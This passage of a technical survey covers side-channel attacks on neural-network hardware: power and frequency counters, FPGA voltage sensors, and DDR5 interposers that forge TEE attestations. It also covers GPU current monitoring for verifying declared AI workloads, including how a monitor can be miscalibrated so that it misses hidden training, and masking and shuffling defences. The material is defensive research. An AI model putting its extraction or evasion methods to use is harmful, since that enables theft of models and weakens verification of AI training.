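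In *PLATYPUS* (2020), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used these counters for power analysis on Intel's server, desktop and laptop processors. Software can get only about 1,000 readings a second, so on a 3 GHz processor each reading adds up the energy of three million clock cycles. To work around this, the team made the processor execute a single instruction repeatedly until its energy use was large enough to measure. According to eeNews Europe's *Tool attacks Intel chips via power meter*, the attack recovered RSA keys from an SGX enclave, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment. David Oswald, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the University of Birmingham that such channels were "previously only relevant to small embedded devices like payment cards".

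Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* lists three possible victims: another user's program, the core of the operating system, and an enclave. A Linux update restricted the energy counters to administrators, which protects against attacks by ordinary programs. It doesn't protect an enclave from an attacker who controls the operating system, so Intel also changed its processors to report an estimate from a model instead of the measured energy when SGX is switched on.

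### Clock speed as a power meter

A processor's clock speed can also reveal its power draw, because modern processors slow down when they get close to a power limit. Some data makes the processor flip more bits, which draws more power and may force it to run more slowly. The program then takes longer, even if it executes the same instructions. For example, a calculation of 300 million cycles takes 100 milliseconds at 3 GHz and 101 milliseconds at 2.97 GHz. An attacker can read the clock speed or time the calculation.

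Researchers described this channel in 2022 under the name Hertzbleed. It weakens the protection that constant-time code provides, because such code fixes the number of steps but not the length of each clock cycle.

### Architectures from a thousand readings a second

In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used the energy counters to recover the architectures of image networks running on an ordinary processor. They simulated a cloud in which the attacker and the victim use separate Docker containers, which isolate programs on one machine. The attacker sends the network one query through its normal interface and records the energy readings while the network answers. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the network, but does need a machine of the same type for profiling.

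At this speed, the boundaries between layers are no longer visible. One convolutional layer can take up more than half of a trace, while a small fully connected layer lasts for only one or two readings. The team trained a neural network to label each reading with a layer type. If they had scored it only on the number of correct labels, it could have mislabelled the short layers and still scored well. They therefore added a second score, which averages the probability of the right label within each layer and multiplies the averages. Averages of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for three layers give a product of only 0.081, whether the layer with the low average is short or long.

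The attack then estimates each layer's settings. The number of kernels is difficult to recognise directly because it has many possible values, so the team estimated the amount of computation instead. A convolutional layer performs

$$M = s_{\text{out}}^2 \cdot k^2 \cdot c_{\text{in}} \cdot c_{\text{out}}$$

multiplications, where $s_{\text{out}}$ is the width of the output, $k$ the width of a kernel, $c_{\text{in}}$ the number of input channels and $c_{\text{out}}$ the number of kernels. Suppose the output is 56 pixels wide, the kernels are 3 by 3, there are 64 input channels, and the energy readings suggest about 225 million multiplications. Each kernel accounts for 56² × 3² × 64, or about 1.81 million, which gives 124.6 kernels. Designers usually choose powers of two, so the answer is probably 128.

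Gao and colleagues trained the attack on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 new ones. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy, or about one wrong, missing or extra layer in 400. Its F1 score, which penalises both false and missed answers, was 99.60% for the layers' settings. The test networks came from the same families as the training networks, such as VGG and ResNet, so these figures don't show how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar design. On a busy server, the counters would also include the energy used by other customers' programs.

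The same method worked about as well with readings of the processor's clock frequency. These were available to any user on a machine running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux.

### Why slow readings favour architecture

Like the magnetic sensor on a graphics card's power cable, the energy counters can show how the workload changes from layer to layer but are too slow to reveal single values. If three million cycles contribute equally and independently to the variation in a reading, even a perfect prediction for one cycle has a correlation of only about 0.0006 (1/√3,000,000) with the total. The number of readings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so an attacker would need tens of millions of them even without other noise.

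Slow readings make weights much harder to recover, but not impossible. As in *Kraken*, an attacker could get a stronger signal by predicting several uses of a weight together. An attacker who can make the processor repeat a step, as in *PLATYPUS*, isn't limited by the sampling rate. A survey by Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, includes an attack that used energy readings and the ReLU function to recover all of a network's parameters from an SGX enclave.

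Large models usually run on graphics processors, which Intel's counters don't measure. Nvidia's cards have their own power sensor, and Sanjaya and colleagues report using its readings to classify the architectures of image networks. This sensor updates only tens of times a second, so it is even less suitable for finding weights.

### A voltage sensor made of logic gates

The user of an FPGA can build a much faster sensor. Cloud providers rent out these reconfigurable chips, and researchers have proposed letting several customers share one to use it more fully. Each customer would have a separate area of the chip, but all areas draw power from the same supply network. When a circuit in one area switches many gates, the voltage drops slightly across the chip:

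$$V_{\text{drop}} = I R + L \frac{dI}{dt}$$

Here $I$ is the current, $R$ the resistance of the supply network and $L$ its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. The voltage falls when a circuit draws more current, and it falls further when the current rises quickly.

Logic gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so the attacker can detect a voltage drop by measuring a delay. The usual sensor is a time-to-digital converter. *DeepStrike* (2021) describes one with 128 stages that takes 200 million readings a second.

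1. A clock signal enters a delay line, which holds it back for a set time.
2. The signal then runs along a chain of 128 identical stages.
3. After a fixed interval, registers record how far it has got. Stages that the signal has reached show a 1, and the rest show a 0.
4. The sensor counts the ones. The attacker has adjusted the delay in advance so that the count is about 90 at normal voltage, which leaves room for it to rise or fall.
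5. When a neighbouring circuit becomes active, the voltage drops, the signal travels more slowly and the count falls.

The initial delay makes the sensor more sensitive because its gates slow down too. Suppose the delay is equivalent to 300 stages and the signal normally covers 390 in the fixed interval, giving a count of 90. If the gates become 1% slower, the signal covers only about 386 and the count drops to 86. Without the initial delay, a count of 90 would drop only to 89.

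In 2018, Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues, in *An Inside Job*, used such sensors to recover cryptographic keys from a circuit elsewhere on the same FPGA, although no signal wire connected the sensors to that circuit. Zhao and Suh published a similar attack that year, measuring voltage with loops of gates that oscillate faster when the voltage is higher. In both attacks, the sensor is an ordinary circuit that the attacker loads onto the chip over the internet.

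### What the sensors revealed about networks

In *Mercury*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked NVDLA, Nvidia's public accelerator design, on an FPGA that also contained their sensor. They generated 160 random networks with two to 16 layers and collected about 2,700 training traces and 200 test traces for each. A trained model then converted each trace directly into a list of layers, much as speech recognition converts sound into words. With one trace per network, its error rate was below 1%. Conditions favoured the attack, though, because a program on the board started the sensor and the network at the same time.

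Yan and colleagues compare their attack with eight earlier ones on FPGA accelerators. The four that recovered weights needed physical access or a malicious circuit hidden in the hardware, and those with a reported number of runs needed at least 10,000. The attacks that used only a sensor on a shared chip, including Yan and colleagues' own, recovered only the architecture. Yan and colleagues say that extracting weights remotely is challenging and leave it for future work. The sensor picks up the activity of the whole accelerator, which performs many multiplications at once. A low sampling rate doesn't explain the difficulty, because delay sensors are fast enough to have revealed cryptographic keys.

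Several groups have recovered a network's inputs. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) reconstructed handwritten digits from a network with two-valued weights. The similarity between original and recovered images reached 79% on the team's own boards and 72% on Amazon's F1 cloud service. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), the sensor had to be in the row of logic next to the accelerator, and other activity nearby could spoil the result. Yan and colleagues, however, didn't need to choose the sensor's position.

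The digits measured only 28 by 28 pixels, but Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, reconstructed photographs in colour at 224 by 224 pixels. As the team stresses, some of the colour and detail did not come from the measurements. The researchers enlarged a grey image and used trained models to add plausible colours. The victim circuit contained only the first convolutional layer, which they had isolated to get a clean signal.

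In a second version, the attacker recovers the Hamming weight of each pixel, which is the number of ones in its binary brightness value, instead of the brightness itself. The resulting picture looks strange because nearly identical shades can have very different Hamming weights. Brightness level 127 has seven ones in binary, for example, while 128 has only one. Etim and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures converted this way, so an attacker can learn what a photograph shows without recovering its true colours.

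### Which readings a customer can still take

The public evidence on access is several years old in places, and providers can change it without notice.

| Reading | Who could take it |
|---|---|
| Intel's energy counters, on ordinary Linux | Only administrators, since the *PLATYPUS* update |
| Intel's energy counters, in a Docker container | Any container in version 20.10.18; Docker planned a fix for after 19 September 2023 |
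| Intel's energy counters, in an Amazon virtual machine | The virtual machine's administrator, on at least one older type (c4.8xlarge) in 2023 |
| Processor clock frequency | Any user on Ubuntu 18.04.6 in 2023 |
| Delay sensor on an FPGA | Any customer who shares the chip with the victim |

The second and third rows come from Gao and colleagues, who told Docker's security team about the container problem in July 2023. It is unclear whether Amazon still allows the readings on that type of machine.

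The delay sensor is the most powerful of these instruments, but an attacker currently cannot place one next to a victim's circuit on Amazon's service. Etim and colleagues explain that Amazon assigns each FPGA to one customer at a time, both on F1 and on F2, which replaced F1 as the current service in December 2024. The researchers who recovered digits on F1 must therefore have supplied both the victim circuit and the sensor. Their result shows that the hardware leaks, and the attack would become a practical threat if a provider let customers share an FPGA.

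### Probes on the memory bus

An insider can open the server and attach instruments to it. Cloud providers offer confidential computing to protect against insiders. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment on the server (SGX or TDX on Intel processors, SEV-SNP on AMD's). The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory. It also issues an attestation, a signed statement that the machine is genuine and has its protections switched on. The customer checks the attestation before sending any secrets.

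Encrypted data still has to travel between processor and memory, and an insider can capture it with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The captured signals are digital and much cleaner than power traces. An early attack of this kind, Membuster, used only the memory addresses that a program accessed. According to *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), these were enough to identify the English words that someone looked up in a protected dictionary program.

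The equipment for such attacks used to cost around $170,000. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented a version for under $1,000 in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They built their interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts, and it works with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier, but according to Intel (2025), they only affected servers with the older DDR4.

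All three attacks exploit how these servers encrypt their memory. To protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, which turns the same data into the same encrypted block each time. An attacker can't decrypt a block but can recognise it when it reappears.

Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine. The interposer records only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the team first changed the operating system to place the relevant data on that channel. They also forced the processor to use the memory instead of its caches, and slowed down the protected program to synchronize it with the recording equipment. The program then signed a statement with an elliptic-curve signature. To save time, it processed the secret nonce several bits at a time and looked up the matching multiple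 of a point in a table. The team recorded the encrypted form of each table entry as the program filled the table, then matched later encrypted blocks to these recordings.

For example, suppose the program takes two bits at a time, and the entries for 00, 01, 10 and 11 appear on the bus as blocks beginning with A7, 3C, 91 and E0. If the program then uses 91, 3C and E0, the nonce begins with 10, 01 and 11. As in the attacks on phones, an attacker can compute the private key from a complete nonce, so the attack needed only one signature.

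Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Intel and AMD both regard the attack as outside what their products protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason the company plans no fix.

### What a forged attestation means for a rented model

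With the stolen key, a server's operator can sign attestations for a machine that has no protection. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors have a confidential computing mode and their own attestation. Chuang and colleagues could present an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran two applications, including an interface to a language model, without any protection and still passed Nvidia's check. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them saying attackers can "run AI workloads without any TEE protections".

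The team did not read any weights from a graphics processor. But a company may send its encrypted model to a rented machine and release the key only after a valid attestation. A dishonest operator who passed this check with an unprotected machine could get the key and copy the weights. The copy would be exact, unlike one built from thousands of noisy correlations.

This matters most where customers rely on attestation because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found such cases among blockchain projects that let anyone contribute a server from any location. These projects have since begun to check where machines are located, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also describes this approach. For a company that runs its model in its own data centre or a large provider's, the risk depends mainly on who can enter the building.

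An operator may not need a probe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the seed the processor uses to derive its attestation key.

### Weights from data-centre accelerators

No published attack appears to have recovered weights from a data-centre accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200, by measuring its power draw or emissions. The closest results are from Nvidia's small Jetson boards and from a gaming card on which the *Kraken* team found traces of individual weights from one metre away. An insider could get further in recovering a network's architecture. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites a recent attack by Xiao and colleagues that reads network architectures from a graphics processor's emissions at long range.

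Two other attacks have extracted weights from server hardware without measuring a processor's power draw or emissions. DeepSteal, which Gao and colleagues discuss, uses rowhammer, an effect in which rapid access to one row of memory cells disturbs neighboring cells. The attacker can do this just by running software on the same machine, but must know the network's architecture. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that obtained weights from patterns in encrypted data.

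A memory interposer would not work on an H200's own memory, because that memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no socket between them. The power supply cable is easy to reach, but measuring it gives little detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the signal from AI work on an H200 lies below about 20 kHz. One cycle at that frequency takes 50 microseconds, in which the processor completes tens of thousands of clock cycles. An insider who wanted individual weights would have to measure much closer to the chip, beneath its heatsink, while the chip served other users.

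Many insiders would also have an easier way. An administrator who can read the model's files has no use for a side channel.

### Checking what a graphics processor is doing

The signal in the supply cable shows what kind of work a processor is doing, which could help with oversight. If governments agree to limit the training of powerful models, an inspector will need to know whether a data centre is training a model or only running one. The inspector can't rely on the processor's own sensors, because the operator controls the software that reads them and could report false values. The inspector's own probe would avoid this problem, but someone would have to install and guard it.

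Gargiulo and Kulp monitored a single H200 GPU with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clips around a cable and measures changes in its current. They recorded the GPU running 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and unrelated computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training is recognisable mainly because the power draw dips when the processor updates the weights, a step limited by memory speed.

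Such a classifier needs examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) starts from declared work instead. The operator declares what the processor will do, and the inspector checks whether the current looks like that work. The experiment used the same type of card and probe, 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle.

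1. The inspector records the current during declared work and cuts the recording into windows of five seconds.
2. A program calculates 25 features of each window, such as how the signal is spread over different frequencies. None of them depends on the overall strength of the current.
3. An isolation forest learns from these features what declared work looks like. This method splits the data at random again and again, and gives a high score to any window that it can separate from the others in a few splits.
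4. The inspector sets an alarm threshold with a second set of recordings of declared work, so that 5% of those windows lie above it. With 340 windows, that is 17.
5. During monitoring, the program scores a new window every second. It raises an alarm if three of five successive windows are above the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

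Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The processor generated text for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of up to about six an hour. The margin between declared and undeclared work was also thin, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71.

### When the check fails

The check depends on the recordings of declared work. If they leave out something the operator legitimately does, the check normally fails in a way the inspector would notice at once. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the processor was idle.

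Other mistakes are harder to notice. In one test, the isolation forest learned only from text generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also contained idle time. The forest gave idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. Training during the recordings can have the same effect, so the inspector has to supervise the recordings.

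A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be broken. Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with work that the inspector knows to be training. The working monitor flagged all windows of such work, and the broken one flagged only 0.17%. Even this test can miss a partly compromised monitor, which may still flag ordinary training because it looks so different from declared work, but no longer flag training that is better hidden. The test work should therefore resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training that the inspector is worried about.

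The recordings also have to cover several days, because a set made in a few minutes during one session wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

An alarm shows only that the processor is doing something undeclared. Harmless computing unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The method is also untested at the scale an agreement would cover. Large training runs use thousands of processors, and a commercial operator might have to declare many models and let inspectors record them under constantly changing loads.

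## What protects a chip, and at what cost?

Smartcard makers have worked on defences against power analysis since the late 1990s, and some carry over to neural networks with little change. Constant-time code, for example, stops an attacker from identifying an activation function by how long it takes. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) presents constant-time versions of five functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The curved functions share an approximation that takes the same steps for every input. A template attack still broke a weaker defence that only disturbs the timing.

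Other smartcard defences depend on how people use a card. A card can limit how often it uses a key, and a bank can replace the key. But a camera that analyses 30 frames a second produces 300,000 traces in under three hours, as many as *BarraCUDA* needed on average to recover a weight on the Jetson Orin Nano. The camera's maker can't cap the number of traces without stopping the camera from working. A secure element can store the key to an encrypted model, but it is too slow to run most networks.

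### Splitting a multiplication into random parts

Masking splits each sensitive value into random parts, and the chip calculates only with the parts. Suppose a chip has to multiply the secret weight 7 by the input 20 and keeps the remainder after division by 256, as an 8-bit register does. It draws a random number $r$ from 0 to 255, here 150. The other part of the input is 20 − 150 = −130, which is 126 modulo 256. The chip multiplies both parts by the weight:

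$$7 \cdot 126 = 882 \equiv 114, \qquad 7 \cdot 150 = 1050 \equiv 26 \pmod{256}$$

The results add up to 140, the correct product.

An attacker who knows the input and guesses the weight correctly predicts 140, but the chip handles only 114 and 26. If the same input comes again and $r$ is 33, the chip handles 165 and 231. As $r$ runs from 0 to 255, $7r$ modulo 256 takes every value in that range exactly once, and so does the other product, so each part is equally likely to be any of those values, whatever the input. Without $r$, the attacker can't predict either part, and correlation doesn't reveal the weight.

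Masking only the input still leaves a trace of some weights. If the weight is 8, both products always end in three zeros, so each contains 2.5 ones on average instead of 4. This average doesn't change with the input, but an attacker with a profiling device might recognise it. Fetching the weight from memory also gives off a signal.

In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (2022), Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues therefore split the weights as well. In the example, the weight 7 could become 200 and 63, which add up to 263, or 7 modulo 256. The chip must now compute four products.

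| | Input part 126 | Input part 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight part 200 | 112 | 48 |
| Weight part 63 | 2 | 234 |

They add up to 396, which is again 140 modulo 256. How the chip adds them matters, because the left column alone gives 114, a value that depends on the whole weight. In the method of Athanasiou and colleagues, the chip keeps two running totals. It needs only one random number to protect an entire weighted sum, which it adds to one total and subtracts from the other before the first product.

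If the chip split each value into three parts, it would need nine products. This is why the overhead of masking grows with the square of the level of protection, as *Double Strike* (2026) notes.

### Numbers that don't wrap around

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019), in *MaskedNet*, built the first masked neural network accelerator and found that the sign of a masked value can reveal something about the input. Ciphers rarely have this problem because most of them calculate with remainders, as in the example above. Networks normally use ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result. If the input is 20, subtracting a random number from 0 to 255 gives a negative result for 235 of the 256 possible numbers. If the input is 200, it does so for only 55.

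The team hid the sign with circuits that calculate each bit together with its opposite, to keep the power draw nearly constant. With 40,000 traces, a statistical test could still tell positive from negative. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changed the network itself, training it to calculate with remainders throughout. This lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% on handwritten digits and less than 1% on small photographs.

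Floating-point numbers, which many image and language models use, are even harder to split into random parts because splitting them loses precision. Athanasiou and colleagues therefore first converted their networks to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point.

### Why ReLU is the hard step

A chip can calculate a weighted sum of split values without recombining their parts. But ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so the chip needs the sign of the recombined total to apply it.

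In the usual 8-bit format for signed numbers, the values 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1, so the top bit is 1 only for negative numbers. Suppose a neuron's total is −14, or 242 in this format, and its parts are 120 and 122. Both parts have a top bit of 0, but their sum has a top bit of 1. If the second part were 150 instead, the total would be +14. The sign depends on the carries from the lower bits, so the chip can't read it from either part alone. Adding the parts would give the sign at once, but it would also put the unprotected total in a register.

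*MaskedNet* computes the carries one bit at a time in a chain of 19 small lookup tables, each of which hides its result with a fresh random bit. Athanasiou and colleagues convert the total into two parts that combine by exclusive-or, which has no carries. For example, 242 is 11110010 in binary, which can be split into 10101010 and 01011000. The top bits, 1 and 0, are now enough to determine the sign, and the chip keeps them apart. It converts the result back into parts that combine by addition, then multiplies the total by a masked 0 or 1. Each ReLU uses five random numbers.

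Comparisons cause the same difficulty. To pick the class with the highest score, the chip needs the sign of the difference between two scores. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extracts the sign with lookup tables. Its masked network, which has two-valued weights, runs 42% faster than one built with the earlier software method.

### What masked designs cost

The table compares each design with its own unprotected version unless another baseline is listed. Lookup tables and registers are the basic building blocks of an FPGA.

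| Design | Type of network | Time | Circuit area |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* (2019) | Two-valued weights, on an FPGA | 2.3 times | 2.7 times the lookup tables, 1.8 times the registers |
| *BoMaNet* (2020) | Two-valued weights, on an FPGA | 1.035 times | 5.9 times |
| *ModuloNET* (2022) | Two-valued weights, on an FPGA | Nearly the same as *BoMaNet* | 34% to 43% fewer lookup tables and registers than *BoMaNet* |
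| Athanasiou and colleagues (2022) | Fixed-point weights, in software | About 5 times for fully connected networks, 2 to 3 times for convolutional ones | No added circuits |

*MaskedNet* sends the two parts through the same adders one after the other, so the calculation takes about twice as long. *BoMaNet* (2020), the first accelerator with every step masked, is almost as fast as an unprotected design but needs nearly six times the area. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a masked design that needed only 64% more area but had an energy overhead of 5.5 times, which would matter in a drone or a phone.

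These figures probably understate the overhead for a commercial accelerator. Multiplying by a two-valued weight only keeps or reverses a sign, whereas masking both factors of an 8-bit multiplication takes four products instead of one. The *MaskedNet* accelerator also ran at only 24 MHz. None of these designs is a graphics processor or a phone accelerator, where multipliers take up much of the chip and buyers choose largely by speed.

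### When masking fails

Masking protects against an attacker who analyses one moment, or one part, at a time. The parts together still determine the secret, so an attacker can combine their signals. Dubey and colleagues tested this on *MaskedNet*. An ordinary correlation attack succeeded after about 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but failed even after 100,000 with them on. With the random numbers still on, the team then squared each reading's deviation from the average, which combines the signals of the two parts, and the attack succeeded after about 3,700 traces.

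That result came from a board with very little noise, and the team expects all the attacks to need more traces in practice. Noise affects the combined attack most, because multiplying two noisy signals also multiplies their noise. Masking is therefore much stronger on a noisy chip. Adding more parts makes the attack harder still, but the overhead grows quadratically, as described above.

Many masked designs come with a mathematical proof of security, usually against an attacker who can read a limited number of intermediate values without error. A real trace contains some information about all the intermediate values. *t-Probing (In-)Security* (2026) describes a single-trace attack on a step used in post-quantum cryptography. The step was protected by tenth-order masking, which normally splits each secret value into eleven parts, and the masking scheme had such a proof. A chip with a proven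 design therefore still needs to be measured once it is finished.

### Changing the order of operations

Shuffling adds less overhead than masking. The chip performs the same multiplications in a new random order each time, so the attacker doesn't know which moment corresponds to which weight.

Suppose a chip shuffles the order in which it multiplies a neuron's 20 inputs by their weights. At any fixed moment, it then handles a given weight in only one trace out of 20. The attacker's correlation falls to about a twentieth, so the attack needs 20², or 400, times as many traces. If the attacker adds up the readings from all 20 moments, the sum always contains the signal they want, along with noise from the other 19 multiplications, and the attack needs only about 20 times as many traces. For a microcontroller where 200 traces were enough to recover a weight without shuffling, that would mean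 about 4,000. Shuffling slows the attack but doesn't remove the leak, because the average signal still depends on the weight.

Shuffling the multiplications also doesn't hide how long an activation function takes. And the attacker may be able to read the shuffled order from the trace, since the chip has to generate and store that order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a shuffling procedure hardened against this.

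*MACPruning* (2025) goes further by randomly ignoring input pixels, mostly less important ones, and skipping their multiplications. This shifts the rest of the trace and removes some of the values the attacker needs. It avoids the overhead of masking, but *Double Strike* broke the defence within a year.

### Protecting chips already sold

A company that uses someone else's accelerator can't add masked circuits to it. Shuffling individual multiplications doesn't suit such an accelerator either, because the chip performs many at once. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) looked for a defence that works on Google's Edge TPU without changing the hardware or its built-in software.

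One defence is to train several versions of each layer's weights and have the device pick one version of each layer at random every time it runs the network. Versions are also picked at random during training, so that any combination works, and a penalty for similarity encourages them to differ. A network with ten layers and three versions of each has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations.

The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction such as "if the random number is 2, use version 2", so it multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds them up. In convolutional layers, where the weights have to be fixed in advance, it calculates the results for all versions in random order and multiplies the unwanted results by 0.

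The team measured the leak with Welch's t-test. Switching between two versions leaves the difference between the averages unchanged but makes the readings vary more, so $t$ falls roughly as

$$t \approx \frac{K}{\sqrt{C\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2 + C_0}}$$

where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the distance between the two versions, and $K$, $C$ and $C_0$ are constants that depend on the chip and the measurements. In a small network for handwritten digits, the highest $t$ in the second layer fell from 312 to 101. In the first layer it fell only from 155 to 152, which the team attributes to the signal from the inputs, as the method protects only the weights.

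In a variant of EfficientNet, the team protected the first two layers by using three versions of each. The highest $t$ fell by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second, and accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 87.1%. But classifying an image took 62 milliseconds instead of 19.5, so a camera could process only 16 images a second instead of 51.

With eight very different versions, the $t$-values for most of the digit network's second layer fell below the usual limit of 4.5. However, that test used 20,000 traces, while the earlier one used 100,000. Since $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces, 4.5 in the smaller test corresponds to about 10 in the larger one. The t-test also doesn't measure how many traces an attacker would need to recover a weight. In convolutional layers, the chip still uses every version in every run, much as with shuffling. Since the versions are interchangeable,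 an attacker would need only one version of each layer to make a working copy.

### Noise and shielding

A chip can also run extra circuits whose random activity adds noise to the attacker's measurements. When the noise is much larger than the signal, doubling the noise roughly quadruples the number of traces an attacker needs. However, the extra circuits use power, and an attacker who collects enough traces can still average out the noise.

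Metal shielding works very well against an attacker at a distance. According to Horvath and colleagues in *Kraken*, it would solve the problem of far-field leakage without masking or shuffling. It does much less against someone who can open the device. The researchers who attacked the Fairphone, for example, removed its metal lids. Shielding also doesn't stop an attacker from measuring the power supply. It therefore suits a computer in a locked room better than a camera sold to the public.

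In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues propose a countermeasure with less overhead for 16-bit networks. The chip would start each weighted sum with the bias, instead of starting at zero and adding the bias at the end as it normally does. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which would raise the number of combinations from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. A well-equipped attacker could still search that many, and then recover the remaining weights one at a time. The countermeasure also requires biases, which the convolutional layers of the standard EfficientNet don't have.

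### Restricting sensors in shared machines

When attackers take measurements through software, an operator can block their access to the readings. Limiting Intel's energy counters to administrators has little downside, though it causes some inconvenience for people who use them to make programs more efficient. Clock speed is harder to hide because an attacker can estimate it by timing a calculation. Running the chip at a constant speed would sacrifice performance or waste energy.

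A cloud provider that lets customers share an FPGA can inspect each circuit before loading it. Loops of gates that oscillate are fairly easy to find and reject. A delay sensor is harder to ban because it can consist of the same chains of logic as ordinary adders. Giving each FPGA to a single customer, as Amazon does, avoids the problem but leaves part of the chip idle when a customer needs only a small circuit.

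### What encryption hides

Many designs for secure accelerators encrypt the weights in off-chip memory. According to *SeDA* (2025), these designs typically use AES for encryption and a hash function to detect tampering. The encryption circuits have to keep up with the memory, so a fast accelerator needs many of them, and checking the hashes adds memory traffic. *SeDA* reports reducing the performance overhead by about 12% for both server and edge accelerators.

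Encrypting the weights in memory protects them from someone who copies the memory or probes the memory bus, unless they can break the encryption. It doesn't hide which addresses the chip reads, or when. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used these access patterns to work out the architecture and parameters of encrypted models. The chip also has to decrypt each weight before multiplying by it, and the partial sums then leak as they would without encryption. A trusted execution environment has the same limitation.

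Encrypting the weights also gives the attacker a new target, the key. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a model with a billion 8-bit weights fills 62.5 million blocks. If they all use one key, a single pass through the model gives an attacker 62.5 million decryptions to measure, and recovering the key would reveal every weight exactly. The AES circuit therefore needs its own masking, but chip designers have more than twenty years of practice at masking AES.

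Designers do accept the overhead of such protection when the circuit is small. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a data-centre chip that checks its start-up software. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2026), in *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA*, put the area overhead of Caliptra's masked circuit for digital signatures at about six times. They made one step of the signature calculation 12 times faster with 87% fewer lookup tables. A root of trust takes up little of a large chip, so multiplying the area of one part adds little to the whole. Doing the same to the multipliers of an AI accelerator would affect most of the chip.

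### Who pays

The chip's manufacturer would have to build the defence, but the customer owns the model and would lose the most from a theft. Masking would make the chip larger or slower, so it would compare badly with competing products unless customers asked for protection and paid for it. So far, vendors have mostly left the problem to others, as Nvidia did when it advised users to prevent physical access.

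A company that sells devices can take some steps itself. It can limit protection to the layers an attacker needs first, as Kurian and colleagues did, though this still slows the product. It can also keep the most valuable model in its own data centre, but then it has to pay for the servers, and the device stops working when the connection fails.

### Independent tests

Smartcard makers have a stronger incentive to protect their chips, because banks and governments often won't buy an uncertified one. Under Common Criteria, an international certification system, the manufacturer pays an independent laboratory to attack the product. The laboratory rates each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it required, and a chip for the most sensitive uses has to withstand highly capable attackers. The European Union has had its own version of this system, EUCC, since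 February 2025. Another international standard, ISO/IEC 17825, covers testing cryptographic modules for side-channel leaks with methods such as the t-test.

No comparable public scheme appears to test whether an AI accelerator leaks a neural network's weights. A phone or camera may contain a certified secure element, but its certificate doesn't cover the processor running the network. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for digital products, lists smartcards and secure elements among its critical products but has no separate entry for AI accelerators.

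Such a test is already technically possible, since *BarraCUDA* used the t-test to find leaking weights. Certifying a product would be harder, because the result depends on the network, the number format and the software as well as the chip. TensorRT, for instance, may implement the same calculation differently on another device. A laboratory would also have to decide how much leakage to accept, since a thief doesn't need every weight exactly.

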